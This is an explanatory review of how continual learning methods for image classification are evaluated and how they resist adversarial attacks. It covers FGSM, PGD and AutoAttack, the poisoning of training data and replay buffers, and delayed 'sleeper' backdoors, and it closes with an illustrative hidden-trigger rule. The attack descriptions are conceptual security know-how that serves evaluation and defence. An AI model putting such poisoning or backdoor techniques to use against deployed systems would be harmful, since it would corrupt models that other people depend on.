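# Testing the adversarial robustness of continual learning methods

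## Continual learning and adversarial attacks: the ideas needed

Continual learning, also called lifelong or incremental learning, means training one model on a sequence of tasks without full access to the data from earlier tasks. Much of the interest in it is practical. Large neural networks are expensive to train, and training one only on new data tends to make it much worse at what it already does well. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note in their review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that practitioners in industry therefore tend to retrain from scratch on all the data.

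Adversarial robustness, which has its own literature separate from continual learning, is how well a model performs when someone deliberately alters its training data or test inputs. A continual learner gives an attacker more opportunities to do this than a model trained once.

### A model that learns in sequence

The running example is Split-CIFAR10, a small benchmark built from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. Split-CIFAR10 splits the classes into five pairs, and each pair is one task. In the usual order, the pairs are airplanes and automobiles, birds and cats, deer and dogs, frogs and horses, and ships and trucks. The model trains on one task at a time. During task 3, it sees only deer and dogs, plus whatever the method has saved from tasks 1 and 2. The engineer saves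 a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each task, so a full run produces five checkpoints.

The same benchmark name can refer to different designs. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) use "Split-CIFAR10" for ten steps of one class each, which is a different test from five steps of two classes each. Comparing two published results therefore requires checking the number of steps first.

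A network trained on this sequence forgets earlier tasks unless something is done to prevent it. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the current data. Training on birds and cats therefore changes the same weights that distinguished airplanes from automobiles, and no term in the loss keeps them near their old values. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found that even a little training on new data sharply reduced performance on the old data. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic because it was so much worse than human forgetting. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it learns both when their data is mixed together.

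Continual learning methods face a stability-plasticity trade-off. Stability means keeping old knowledge, plasticity means being able to learn new things, and a method that improves one often weakens the other. For example, freezing every weight after task 1 would preserve what the model learned about airplanes but prevent it from learning about birds. Storing every image and retraining on all of them would also prevent forgetting, but it would use the memory and computation that continual learning is meant to save. An attacker can target either what the model has kept or what it has yet to learn.

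### The three settings

Two laboratories can train on the same five pairs and still put quite different questions to the model afterwards. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) sorted these into three settings according to what the model knows about the task at test time, in the hope of making papers comparable. For a photograph of a cat, on Split-CIFAR10, they look like this:

| Setting | Question at test time | Accuracy of a blind guess |
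|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This photo comes from task 2: bird or cat? | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | Task unnamed: first or second class of its pair? | 50% |
| Class-incremental | Which of all ten classes? | 10% |

The domain-incremental question is artificial here because cats, dogs, horses and trucks have nothing in common except being the second class in their tasks. It makes more sense for digits, where the question in every task can be whether the digit is odd or even, or for a car that must learn to do the same driving in new weather.

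In the task-incremental setting, an engineer could train five separate networks, one per task, and pick the right one at test time, with no forgetting. A continual learning method therefore has to be more accurate than this solution or use fewer resources. Class-incremental learning is the hardest of the three settings. If cats appear in task 2 and dogs in task 3, ordinary training never presents the two classes together, but the model must still tell them apart at test time.

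The setting also determines what an attack can achieve. In the task-incremental case, the only wrong answer an attack can produce for a cat photo is "bird". In the class-incremental case, there are nine possible wrong answers, eight of them from other tasks. A robustness figure from one setting therefore does not apply to another, even with the same images and attack.

### The main families of method

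One popular family of methods puts a penalty on weight change. When a new task arrives, the method adds a term to the loss that grows as important weights drift from their old values:

$$\ell_{\text{total}}(\theta)=\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^{*})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{*})$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights, $\theta^{*}$ is the weights at the end of the previous task, and $\Sigma$ is an estimate of how much each weight mattered to past tasks. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), the best-known example, computes $\Sigma$ from the Fisher information, which approximates how much a small change in a weight would change the loss. A closely related method, Learning without Forgetting, penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. Weight penalties work reasonably well in the task- and domain-incremental settings but often perform poorly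 in the class-incremental one, where the model must distinguish between classes from different tasks.

Replay keeps a small store of earlier examples, the replay buffer, and mixes them into later training, so that the loss becomes $\ell_{\text{current}}(\theta)+\ell_{\text{replay}}(\theta)$. While the model learns to recognize frogs and horses, it also trains on a few stored images of airplanes, cats and dogs. Some versions train a second model to generate images of the old classes instead of storing real ones. Van de Ven and colleagues call replay perhaps the most widely used approach, and think it may be necessary for large and complex problems.

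The third family gives each task its own parameters, either by reserving parts of the network for it or by adding new parts and freezing the old ones. Used alone, this works only if each input comes with a label identifying its task. Otherwise the model must first infer the task, which is itself a class-incremental problem.

Many methods combine these ideas. iCaRL, which appears in several of the attack studies, stores a few images per class, adds a penalty on changed outputs, and labels a new photo by the class whose stored examples have the nearest average in the network's internal representation. The abbreviation "DER" refers to two methods that give an attacker quite different things to target. In Kluss and Bunzel it means Dynamically Expandable Representation, which adds a new feature extractor at each step. Elsewhere, DER and its variant DER++ mean Dark Experience Replay, which uses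 a buffer.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition that most tests use. Take an image $x$ that the model correctly assigns to class $c$, and let $g_k$ be the model's score for class $k$. A valid image $z$ is adversarial if

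$$\arg\max_{k} g_k(z)\neq c \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-x\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit, and the subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the change. With $p=\infty$, the most common choice for images, $\epsilon$ limits the largest change to any single pixel value. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, set $\epsilon=8/255$ on Split-CIFAR100, a larger relative of the running example with a hundred classes in ten tasks. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this lets every value move by at most eight levels. Kluss and Bunzel use $\epsilon=6$, but they measure the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the two numbers alone don't show which attacker has more freedom.

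Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why changing pixel values by just eight levels out of 255 can matter. If the score is $w^{\top}x$ and the attacker moves each of the $n$ input values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so at $\epsilon=8/255$ the score shifts by about $96m$. The small changes add up because they all push the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, contrary to earlier suggestions that blamed extreme nonlinearity.

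Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. White-box attackers are often unrealistic, but evaluators use them to find the worst case.

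Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack on an image of a cat succeeds if the model classifies it as anything other than a cat, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the class the attacker chose, such as truck. On a task with two classes, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong class.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, takes a single step:

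$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

FGSM keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to raise the loss $L$ for the correct label $y$, which training lowers by changing the weights. The gradient shows which direction increases the loss for each pixel value, and the attack moves every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, this one step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

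One long step can overshoot, since the gradient at $x$ says little about the loss further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ pulls the image back whenever a step carries it past the limit. The attacker can start from the original image or a random point near it, and can repeat the procedure from other starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

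That turned out to be too hopeful as a guide to testing. Croce and Hein showed that PGD with a fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss can fail badly on some models, which then look robust when they are not. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
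- Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which does not change when a model merely scales its scores up or down.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients, only up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and, in all but two cases, got lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered within the allowed limit. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

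The standard AutoAttack does not fit two-class tasks. The DLR loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, and the targeted version in AutoAttack also uses the fourth, but a two-class task has only two scores. This affects Split-CIFAR10 in the task- and domain-incremental settings, and in the class-incremental setting after task 1 if the model then has only two outputs. An evaluator has to replace the DLR component, for example with the older Carlini-Wagner loss, which uses only the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class but depends on the scale of the scores. The paper should report the replacement, because "we ran AutoAttack" no longer describes one fixed procedure.

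### Adversarial training

The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the engineer attacks the training images as the model learns and trains it to label the altered versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that minimise this worst-case loss on average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximisation, which requires several extra gradient computations for every batch.

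Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried adversarial training with FGSM, which takes less computation, and the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. Robustness is harder to achieve on photographs, and the 2017 CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Adversarial training also usually reduces clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) somewhat.

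The formula assumes one fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A continual learner at task 4 can average only over frogs, horses and the examples in its buffer, so training no longer keeps the loss on attacked airplane images low. The robustness that the model acquired in task 1 can fade, as clean accuracy can, though not necessarily at the same rate. This is usually called robust forgetting.

### A timeline of attack points

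Suppose the Split-CIFAR10 model has finished task 3 and is in use. Frogs and horses are about to arrive, ships and trucks will follow. An attacker can act at five points:

| Moment | What the attacker uses or changes | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Now, model in use | Photos sent to the current model | Evasion |
| Now, model in use | The checkpoint from task 1 or 2, as an aid to altering those photos | Evasion by transfer |
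| Task 4 data arrive | Images or labels of frogs and horses | Poisoning |
| Training on task 4 | Stored examples from tasks 1 to 3, or the choice of which to replay | Poisoning or tampering with memory |
| Before task 5 | Data waiting for task 5, or task 4 data built to obstruct it | Poisoning aimed at future learning |

Evasion means changing a test input so that the model's output is wrong. Poisoning means changing training data or stored memory so that the model trained on it is worse. Evasion against the current model is the case closest to ordinary robustness testing. Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) tested it in all three settings in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* and found older tasks easier to attack than recent ones. They used only images of handwritten digits, so their results don't show how far the pattern extends to photographs.

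An attacker who has an older checkpoint doesn't need the current weights. They can compute the perturbation on the model saved after task 1, for example, and send the altered photo to the current version. Kim and Lee, who studied this method, call it a black-box attack. By NIST's wording it looks closer to gray-box, since the attacker knows the architecture and has earlier weights from which the current ones were trained. This connection between the two checkpoints is also a likely reason why such attacks transfer.

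*BrainWash* (2023) shows that poisoning a new task's data can make a model forget earlier tasks. The attacker adds small, bounded noise to the newest task's training images and needs no data from the earlier tasks. The paper distinguishes a "reckless" attacker, who assumes that nobody checks accuracy on the newest task, from a "cautious" one, who keeps that accuracy acceptable to avoid suspicion.

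Attackers can target the buffer itself. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) considers an attacker who can rewrite stored examples but cannot see or change the weights. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) consider an attacker who needs even less access, changing no data and only influencing which stored items the system replays.

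Kluss and Bunzel reverse the direction of the attack by manipulating one step so that a later one becomes hard to learn, even if the later step's own data is clean. In the running example, manipulated frog images in task 4 would leave the model unable to learn to recognise trucks in task 5. This is an attack on plasticity, and accuracy checks at the end of task 4 may not reveal it because it affects classes the model has not yet been trained on.

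### What changes compared with a model trained once

NIST divides attacks by stage, with poisoning in training and evasion in deployment. For a model trained once, these stages are separate, and the chance to poison it ends when training does. But a continual learner deployed after task 3 will train again on task 4, so an attacker can study its behavior, shape the next batch accordingly, observe the result and try again. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) treats this exposure to repeated attacks as the distinctive weakness of continual learning. It classifies attackers by how often they attack across the tasks, whether each attack has a size limit, and whether the poison shifts the data distribution.

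A single attack can also have lasting effects because the buffer carries over from one task to the next. An example corrupted after task 1 can return in four later rounds of training. Sharshar and colleagues also describe "sleeper" backdoors, in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger during one task that starts to work only when a particular class appears later. Sequential training seems to make even simple attacks more harmful, since *PACOL* (2023) reports that swapping labels does significantly more damage to a continual learner than to a model trained offline.

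Some familiar defences work less well in continual learning. Most methods for cleaning training data assume that only a small fraction of it is bad, as *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out. In Split-CIFAR10, an attacker who controls the source of the frog and horse images controls a fifth of the images in the whole run but all of the new images in task 4, so the assumption fails for that task. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* that methods based on weight penalties limit access to old data, often for privacy or storage reasons. These methods therefore cannot track performance on earlier tasks, for example by testing the model on old airplane images.

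A threat model, which states what an attacker knows, can change and wants, must therefore also specify timing when the target is a continual learner. "White-box, untargeted, $\epsilon=8/255$" almost fully describes an evasion test on an ordinary classifier. On Split-CIFAR10, the same description doesn't specify which of the five checkpoints the attacker used to compute the perturbation, which checkpoint received the altered photo, or which task the photo came from.

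## How continual learners are scored on accuracy

Researchers usually test continual learning models only on unaltered inputs. They train a model on one task after another, test each checkpoint and summarize the results in two or three numbers. A robustness test adds an attack to the same procedure, so whatever distorts the accuracy figures will probably distort the robustness figures too.

### The protocol and the accuracy matrix

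The standard evaluation goes like this:

1. Split a dataset into $T$ tasks, each with its own training and test images.
2. Fix the order of the tasks, the setting (task-, domain- or class-incremental) and the size of the replay buffer, if the method has one.
3. Train the model on the first task and save a checkpoint.
4. Test that checkpoint on every task seen so far, and write the accuracies down as one row of a table.
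5. Move on to the next task and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tasks run out.
6. Repeat the whole run with other random seeds, then report the mean and the spread.

The table is called the accuracy matrix. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced it along with several of the metrics below. Entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested every checkpoint on all $T$ tasks, including those the model had not yet trained on. An evaluator who doesn't need forward transfer can leave out the entries for tasks not yet trained on.

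Papers differ in how they carry out the sixth step, which can make their results hard to compare. A seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, and in some studies it also determines which classes go into which task. The figure after the "±" also differs between papers. *Three scenarios for continual learning* gives the standard error over 20 runs. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice in class-incremental work, in *The Lie of the Average*, as giving the standard deviation over three to five random class orders. For the same 20 runs, the standard error is about 4.5 times smaller than the standard deviation.

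### What the metrics measure

Take the first three tasks of Split-CIFAR10 in the task-incremental setting, with these invented accuracies in percent:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | | |
| Task 2 | 80 | 94 | |
| Task 3 | 70 | 85 | 93 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i}=\frac{70+85+93}{3}=82.7$$

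Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal, which holds the accuracy on each task straight after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right)=\frac{(70-95)+(85-94)}{2}=-17$$

A negative value means later training lowered accuracy on earlier tasks, and a positive value means it raised accuracy, which can happen when tasks resemble each other.

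Forgetting, as Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define it, starts from the best accuracy that the model ever had on a task before the final round of training:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T}R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\Big)=\frac{(95-70)+(94-85)}{2}=17$$

Here forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed, because the model was at its best on each task right after learning it. The two measures can differ when accuracy peaks later. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy on task 1 goes from 70 to 80, then to 60 and 50. Its forgetting on that task is 30, measured from the peak of 80, but its backward transfer is −20, measured from the initial 70.

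Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks help with a task that the model has not trained on yet:

$$\text{FWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i}-\bar b_i\right)$$

The term $\bar b_i$ is the accuracy of an untrained network on task $i$. Suppose the checkpoint from task 1 scores 54% on birds and cats, the checkpoint from task 2 scores 56% on deer and dogs, and an untrained network scores 50% on both. Forward transfer is then $(4+6)/2=5$. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) uses the name *forward transfer* mainly for a different quantity, the average accuracy on each new task just after learning it, which is $(94+93)/2=93.5$ in the example.

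Average accuracy has a similar problem. Many class-incremental papers compute it after every task and then take the mean of those values. In the example, the values after the three tasks are 95, 87 and 82.7, so the mean is 88.2, while the final accuracy is 82.7. The gap can be much wider on real benchmarks. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) lists the method iCaRL on CIFAR-100 at 58.8% by this running average and 42.9% by final accuracy.

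None of these numbers is enough alone, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added *intransigence*, which is the accuracy on a new task of a reference model trained on all the data so far, minus the continual learner's accuracy on that task. If the reference model reached 96% on task 3, intransigence there would be $96-93=3$. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that plain sequential training, with no protection against forgetting, did best on this measure. This is unsurprising, since nothing holds such a model back from fitting the newest task, but it isn't a reason to choose that method.

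*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that some of the measured forgetting may be ordinary confusion between similar classes. In the class-incremental setting, the model chooses among four classes after task 2 and among six after task 3, which adds deer and dogs. If the model then mistakes some cats for dogs, accuracy on task 2 falls, and the formula counts the fall as forgetting. The averages also hide large differences between classes. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) measured the gap in forgetting between the most and least forgotten classes within a single step. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the mean gap was always above 55 percentage points and reached 71.

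### The usual datasets

Most image benchmarks come from a handful of older datasets:

| Benchmark | Usual number of tasks | What changes from task to task |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 10 or 20 | Same ten handwritten digits, pixels shuffled in a new fixed pattern |
| Split MNIST | 5 | Two new digits |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 5 | Two new classes of small photos |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 10 or 20 | Ten or five new classes |
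| Split-Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | Twenty new classes, in 64-by-64-pixel photos |

Even permuted MNIST comes in versions that are hard to compare. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 tasks with 1,000 training images each and showed the model each image once. *Three scenarios for continual learning* used ten tasks, with the full training set and 5,000 training steps for each. Showing images more than once can increase forgetting. On a variant with rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that training for five passes instead of one lowered the average accuracy of a network with no protection against forgetting from 53% to 43%, and its backward transfer from −8 to −40 points.

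Much recent work starts from a network pretrained on a large general dataset. Many of these methods freeze the network and learn only a small addition, such as prompts or an average representation for each class. They are often tested on the same benchmarks as earlier methods, so part of their accuracy on "new" classes may come from what the network learned before task 1.

Tests for language models differ considerably, because an agent built on a language model can store what it learns in notes or other saved state without changing any weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) covers software engineering, signal processing, epidemiological and demand forecasting, database queries and strategic games, according to the overview in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). The overview also lists SWE-Bench-CL, which arranges software issues from one code repository in sequence,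 and FutureSim, where the agent forecasts world events from news that arrives in date order.

The largest of these tests is probably *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). It has 120 "ladders" of five connected assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles, and the agent works with nearly 24,000 files and 19 mock applications. An evaluation agent grades the work against 16,125 human-written criteria. The exam tests whether experience on earlier assignments in a ladder helps with later ones, which is closer to measuring forward transfer than forgetting. Separate tests are needed to check whether such agents stay safe as they learn.

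### What the score depends on besides the method

**Task labels at test time.** This choice can matter more than the choice of method. *Three scenarios for continual learning* ran the same methods on split MNIST in all three settings, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
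| Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| Training on all data together | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

EWC looks nearly perfect with task labels, but in the class-incremental setting it does no better than training without any method to prevent forgetting. Its 20% accuracy there is what a model gets if it recognises only the last two of the ten digits it learned. Any evaluation should include the top and bottom rows, because without them a reader can't tell how much of the possible gain a method has achieved.

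Lopez-Paz and Ranzato varied the buffer size on CIFAR-100 from 200 to 5,120 stored images. The accuracy of their method, GEM, which uses the stored images to block updates that would raise the loss on old tasks, rose from 48.7% to 65.4%. iCaRL's accuracy rose only from 43.6% to 50.8%. GEM's lead therefore depended on the buffer size, growing from about five points at 200 images to almost fifteen at 5,120.

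**Task order.** The ten classes in Split-CIFAR10 can be split into five ordered pairs in 113,400 ways, and most papers try a few of them at most. Lai and colleagues ran all 90 possible orders of a smaller setup, with six classes split into three tasks. For one method on CIFAR-100, accuracy differed by up to 20% between the easiest and hardest orders. Samples of three random orders tended to overestimate the mean accuracy and greatly underestimate the spread. Their alternative, EDGE, uses a pre-trained text encoder to measure the similarity between class names, then constructs one easy order and one hard order to run alongside a random one. This takes no more than the usual three runs. EDGE assumes that similarity between neighbouring tasks predicts accuracy, which held for most but not all of the methods they tried.

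In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained four algorithms to predict where other road users will move, a problem from self-driving cars. They trained each algorithm on four tasks in all 24 orders, three times per order. Task order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on newly learned tasks, and nearly all of that came from which task was first. The smallest task had too little data to train a network from scratch.

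This complicates backward transfer, because a model that learns its first task badly has little accuracy to lose on that task and can even improve on it later. Li and colleagues computed backward transfer after every stage and averaged the results, which gives the first task a weight of $\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{11}{18}$, more than the other tasks together. They also found that the ranking of all four algorithms on new-task error was reversed between two task orders that differed only in the last two tasks. The reversal came from noise in the first task, which both orders shared, and one seed per order would not have revealed this. Their tasks are few and unequal in size, so the percentages may not apply to image benchmarks with classes of equal size.

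**Tuning.** A continual learning method has settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a weight penalty. In the usual protocol, the researcher runs the whole sequence of tasks many times with different settings and reports the best result on that same sequence. A real learner at task 1 can't do this, because the data for task 5 doesn't exist yet. Cha and Cho (2024) point out in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* that many well-known papers even use settings tuned on the test data.

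Researchers proposed tuning on one dataset and testing on another with the same number of tasks and classes, such as two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes. They tried 30 combinations of settings for each algorithm, each over five class orders. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading class-incremental algorithms failed to reach their reported performance, and the newest ones tended to fall short most clearly.

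Poor tuning can also make an old method look worse than it is. *Three scenarios for continual learning* got much better results from EWC on split MNIST than several earlier papers had, after trying penalties several orders of magnitude stronger. Tuning on the first task only, as *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) does, is a simpler fix than using a second dataset. But the model has no earlier tasks to forget at that point, so the results give little guidance on how strongly to protect old knowledge.

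Less obvious evaluation choices can also affect the results. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, compared five standard methods on five datasets, with 11 task orders per dataset, and found that changing only how many layers of the network could learn often changed the ranking. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) shows that when data arrives as a continuous stream, the conclusions can also depend on where the evaluator cuts the stream into tasks.

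### Two early critiques, and what changed

Complaints about these evaluations are almost as old as the benchmarks. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that the field was moving to harder datasets while keeping flawed experiments. They asked for five things:

- Later tasks should look enough like earlier ones to cause confusion.
- All tasks should share the same outputs.
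- The model should not get task labels at test time.
- The model should not retrain freely on old tasks.
- There should be more than two tasks.

Permuted MNIST fails the first requirement. Its shuffled digits look nothing like the previous task's digits, so the network is uncertain about them at first. In practice, a new situation often resembles an old one, and the model makes confident mistakes. The common version of split MNIST, which has separate outputs for each task, fails the second and third requirements. Every method did well when Farquhar and Gal ran that version. With shared outputs and no task labels, EWC and a related Bayesian method forgot everything except the newest pair of digits, and only replay of generated images came close to perfect.

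The word "robust" in their title refers to experiments that expose a method's weaknesses, not to resistance to attacks. None of the five requirements involves an attacker, so a method could satisfy them all and still fail on every deliberately altered image. The word "adversarial" can also mislead. Lai and colleagues use "adversarial class sequences" to mean unusually hard class orders, with clean images throughout. Anyone searching for evidence of adversarial robustness has to check whether a paper's experiments include altered inputs, training data or memory.

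The second critique came as a deliberately crude method. GDumb fills a buffer with training images as they arrive, keeping the classes balanced, and does no continual learning whatsoever. When someone asks for a prediction, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with specialised methods in those methods' own test conditions. On class-incremental Split-CIFAR10, where the specialised methods could use each new image only once unless they stored it, the accuracies in percent were:

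| Images in buffer | Experience replay | Replay of the most disturbed images (ER-MIR) | GDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27.5 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| 500 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | 41.3 | 47.6 | 61.3 |

If a network trained only on the buffer wins, the other methods learned very little of lasting use from the rest of the data. But GDumb did not win everywhere. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with 2,000 stored images and unlimited passes over each task's data, it reached 45.2% and iCaRL reached 58.8%. When the model instead started with 50 classes and added the other 50 one at a time, GDumb reached 58.4% and iCaRL 44.2%. GDumb also trained with CutMix, a technique that pastes parts of one training image into another, so some of its lead may come from better training in general. Its accuracy is best treated as a minimum that a replay method should beat with the same buffer.

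Some of this criticism had an effect. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) organized the three settings into a common framework, and researchers shifted their attention from the task-incremental to the class-incremental setting, which meets Farquhar and Gal's requirements for outputs and labels. Storing old examples became standard in that setting, although Farquhar and Gal had warned that even a small store might break privacy laws. Simple baselines also continued to perform well. In *RanDumb* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a fixed random transformation of the pixels with a linear classifier on top beat the representations that deep networks learned from a stream of data.

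Tuning practices have changed the least. In 2024, six years after Farquhar and Gal's paper, Cha and Cho found that the old protocol was still dominant. Studies of training order and trainable layers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many published rankings depend on choices that the researchers never varied.

### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

Even a perfect accuracy protocol would not measure robustness to attack. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, trained networks with defences against altered images and found that the protection on old tasks faded quickly as the weights changed for new ones. The accuracy matrix contains only results on clean images, so it can't show this loss. Measuring it requires a second matrix of results on attacked images.

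Two models with the same accuracy matrix can be very different. For example, we could copy any continual learner for Split-CIFAR10 and add one rule. The rule applies when the 32 red values in the top row of the image, each a whole number from 0 to 255, alternate strictly between even and odd. In that case, the copy outputs a different class from the original. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

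An ordinary photo almost never has this pattern. If even and odd values were equally likely and independent, the chance would be about one in two billion. The copy therefore gives the same answers as the original on the clean test images at every checkpoint, so the two have identical matrices. An attacker who knows the rule can produce the pattern in any photo by changing some values by one level, far below the eight-level limit common in robustness tests. The copy then misclassifies every image it had classified correctly.

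Suppose the original had gone through adversarial training and its final checkpoint still classified 45% of images correctly under an eight-level attack. The copy would classify 0% correctly under a one-level attack. If both models had the accuracy matrix from the worked example, each would have an average accuracy of 82.7, a backward transfer of −17 and a forgetting score of 17.

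## Why robustness is rarely tested, and how existing tests differ

Few continual learning papers report a second accuracy matrix for attacked images, although it requires the same checkpoints and test images as the first, plus an attack. The papers that do report one seldom use the same settings as each other.

### Is there a shared benchmark?

Five searches in early December 2026 found no shared adversarial benchmark for continual learning. Four were searches of the preprint server arXiv for benchmarks, standardized evaluations since December 2025, robust class-incremental learning since June 2025, and security surveys since June 2024. The fifth was a web search for benchmarks, leaderboards and GitHub code. None covered news sites, so they could have missed a very recent project.

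The closest match is *SAE*, a code repository by Liu, Liu and colleagues. It trains class-incremental models with the PyCIL toolbox and runs several attacks on them, including the group's own. It could become the basis of a shared benchmark, but for now it accompanies a single paper about attacks, and none of the seven studies compared below reports results from it.

The word "continual" makes such searches harder because some papers use it for attacks that change over time, whereas in continual learning the tasks change. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, study "continual adversarial defense", in which a model has to withstand new types of attack that arrive one after another. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, uses "continual adaptive robustness" in the same sense.

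Ordinary image classifiers have shared robustness benchmarks, such as RobustBench (2021) and the later MultiRobustBench, which tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, is more like continual learning in this respect. *RoAd-RL* (2026) describes robustness research in reinforcement learning as "highly fragmented", with attack settings, perturbation limits and metrics that differ between studies, and proposes a common library. Some of the causes of inconsistent testing are therefore probably not specific to continual learning.

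### Separate communities and the focus on forgetting

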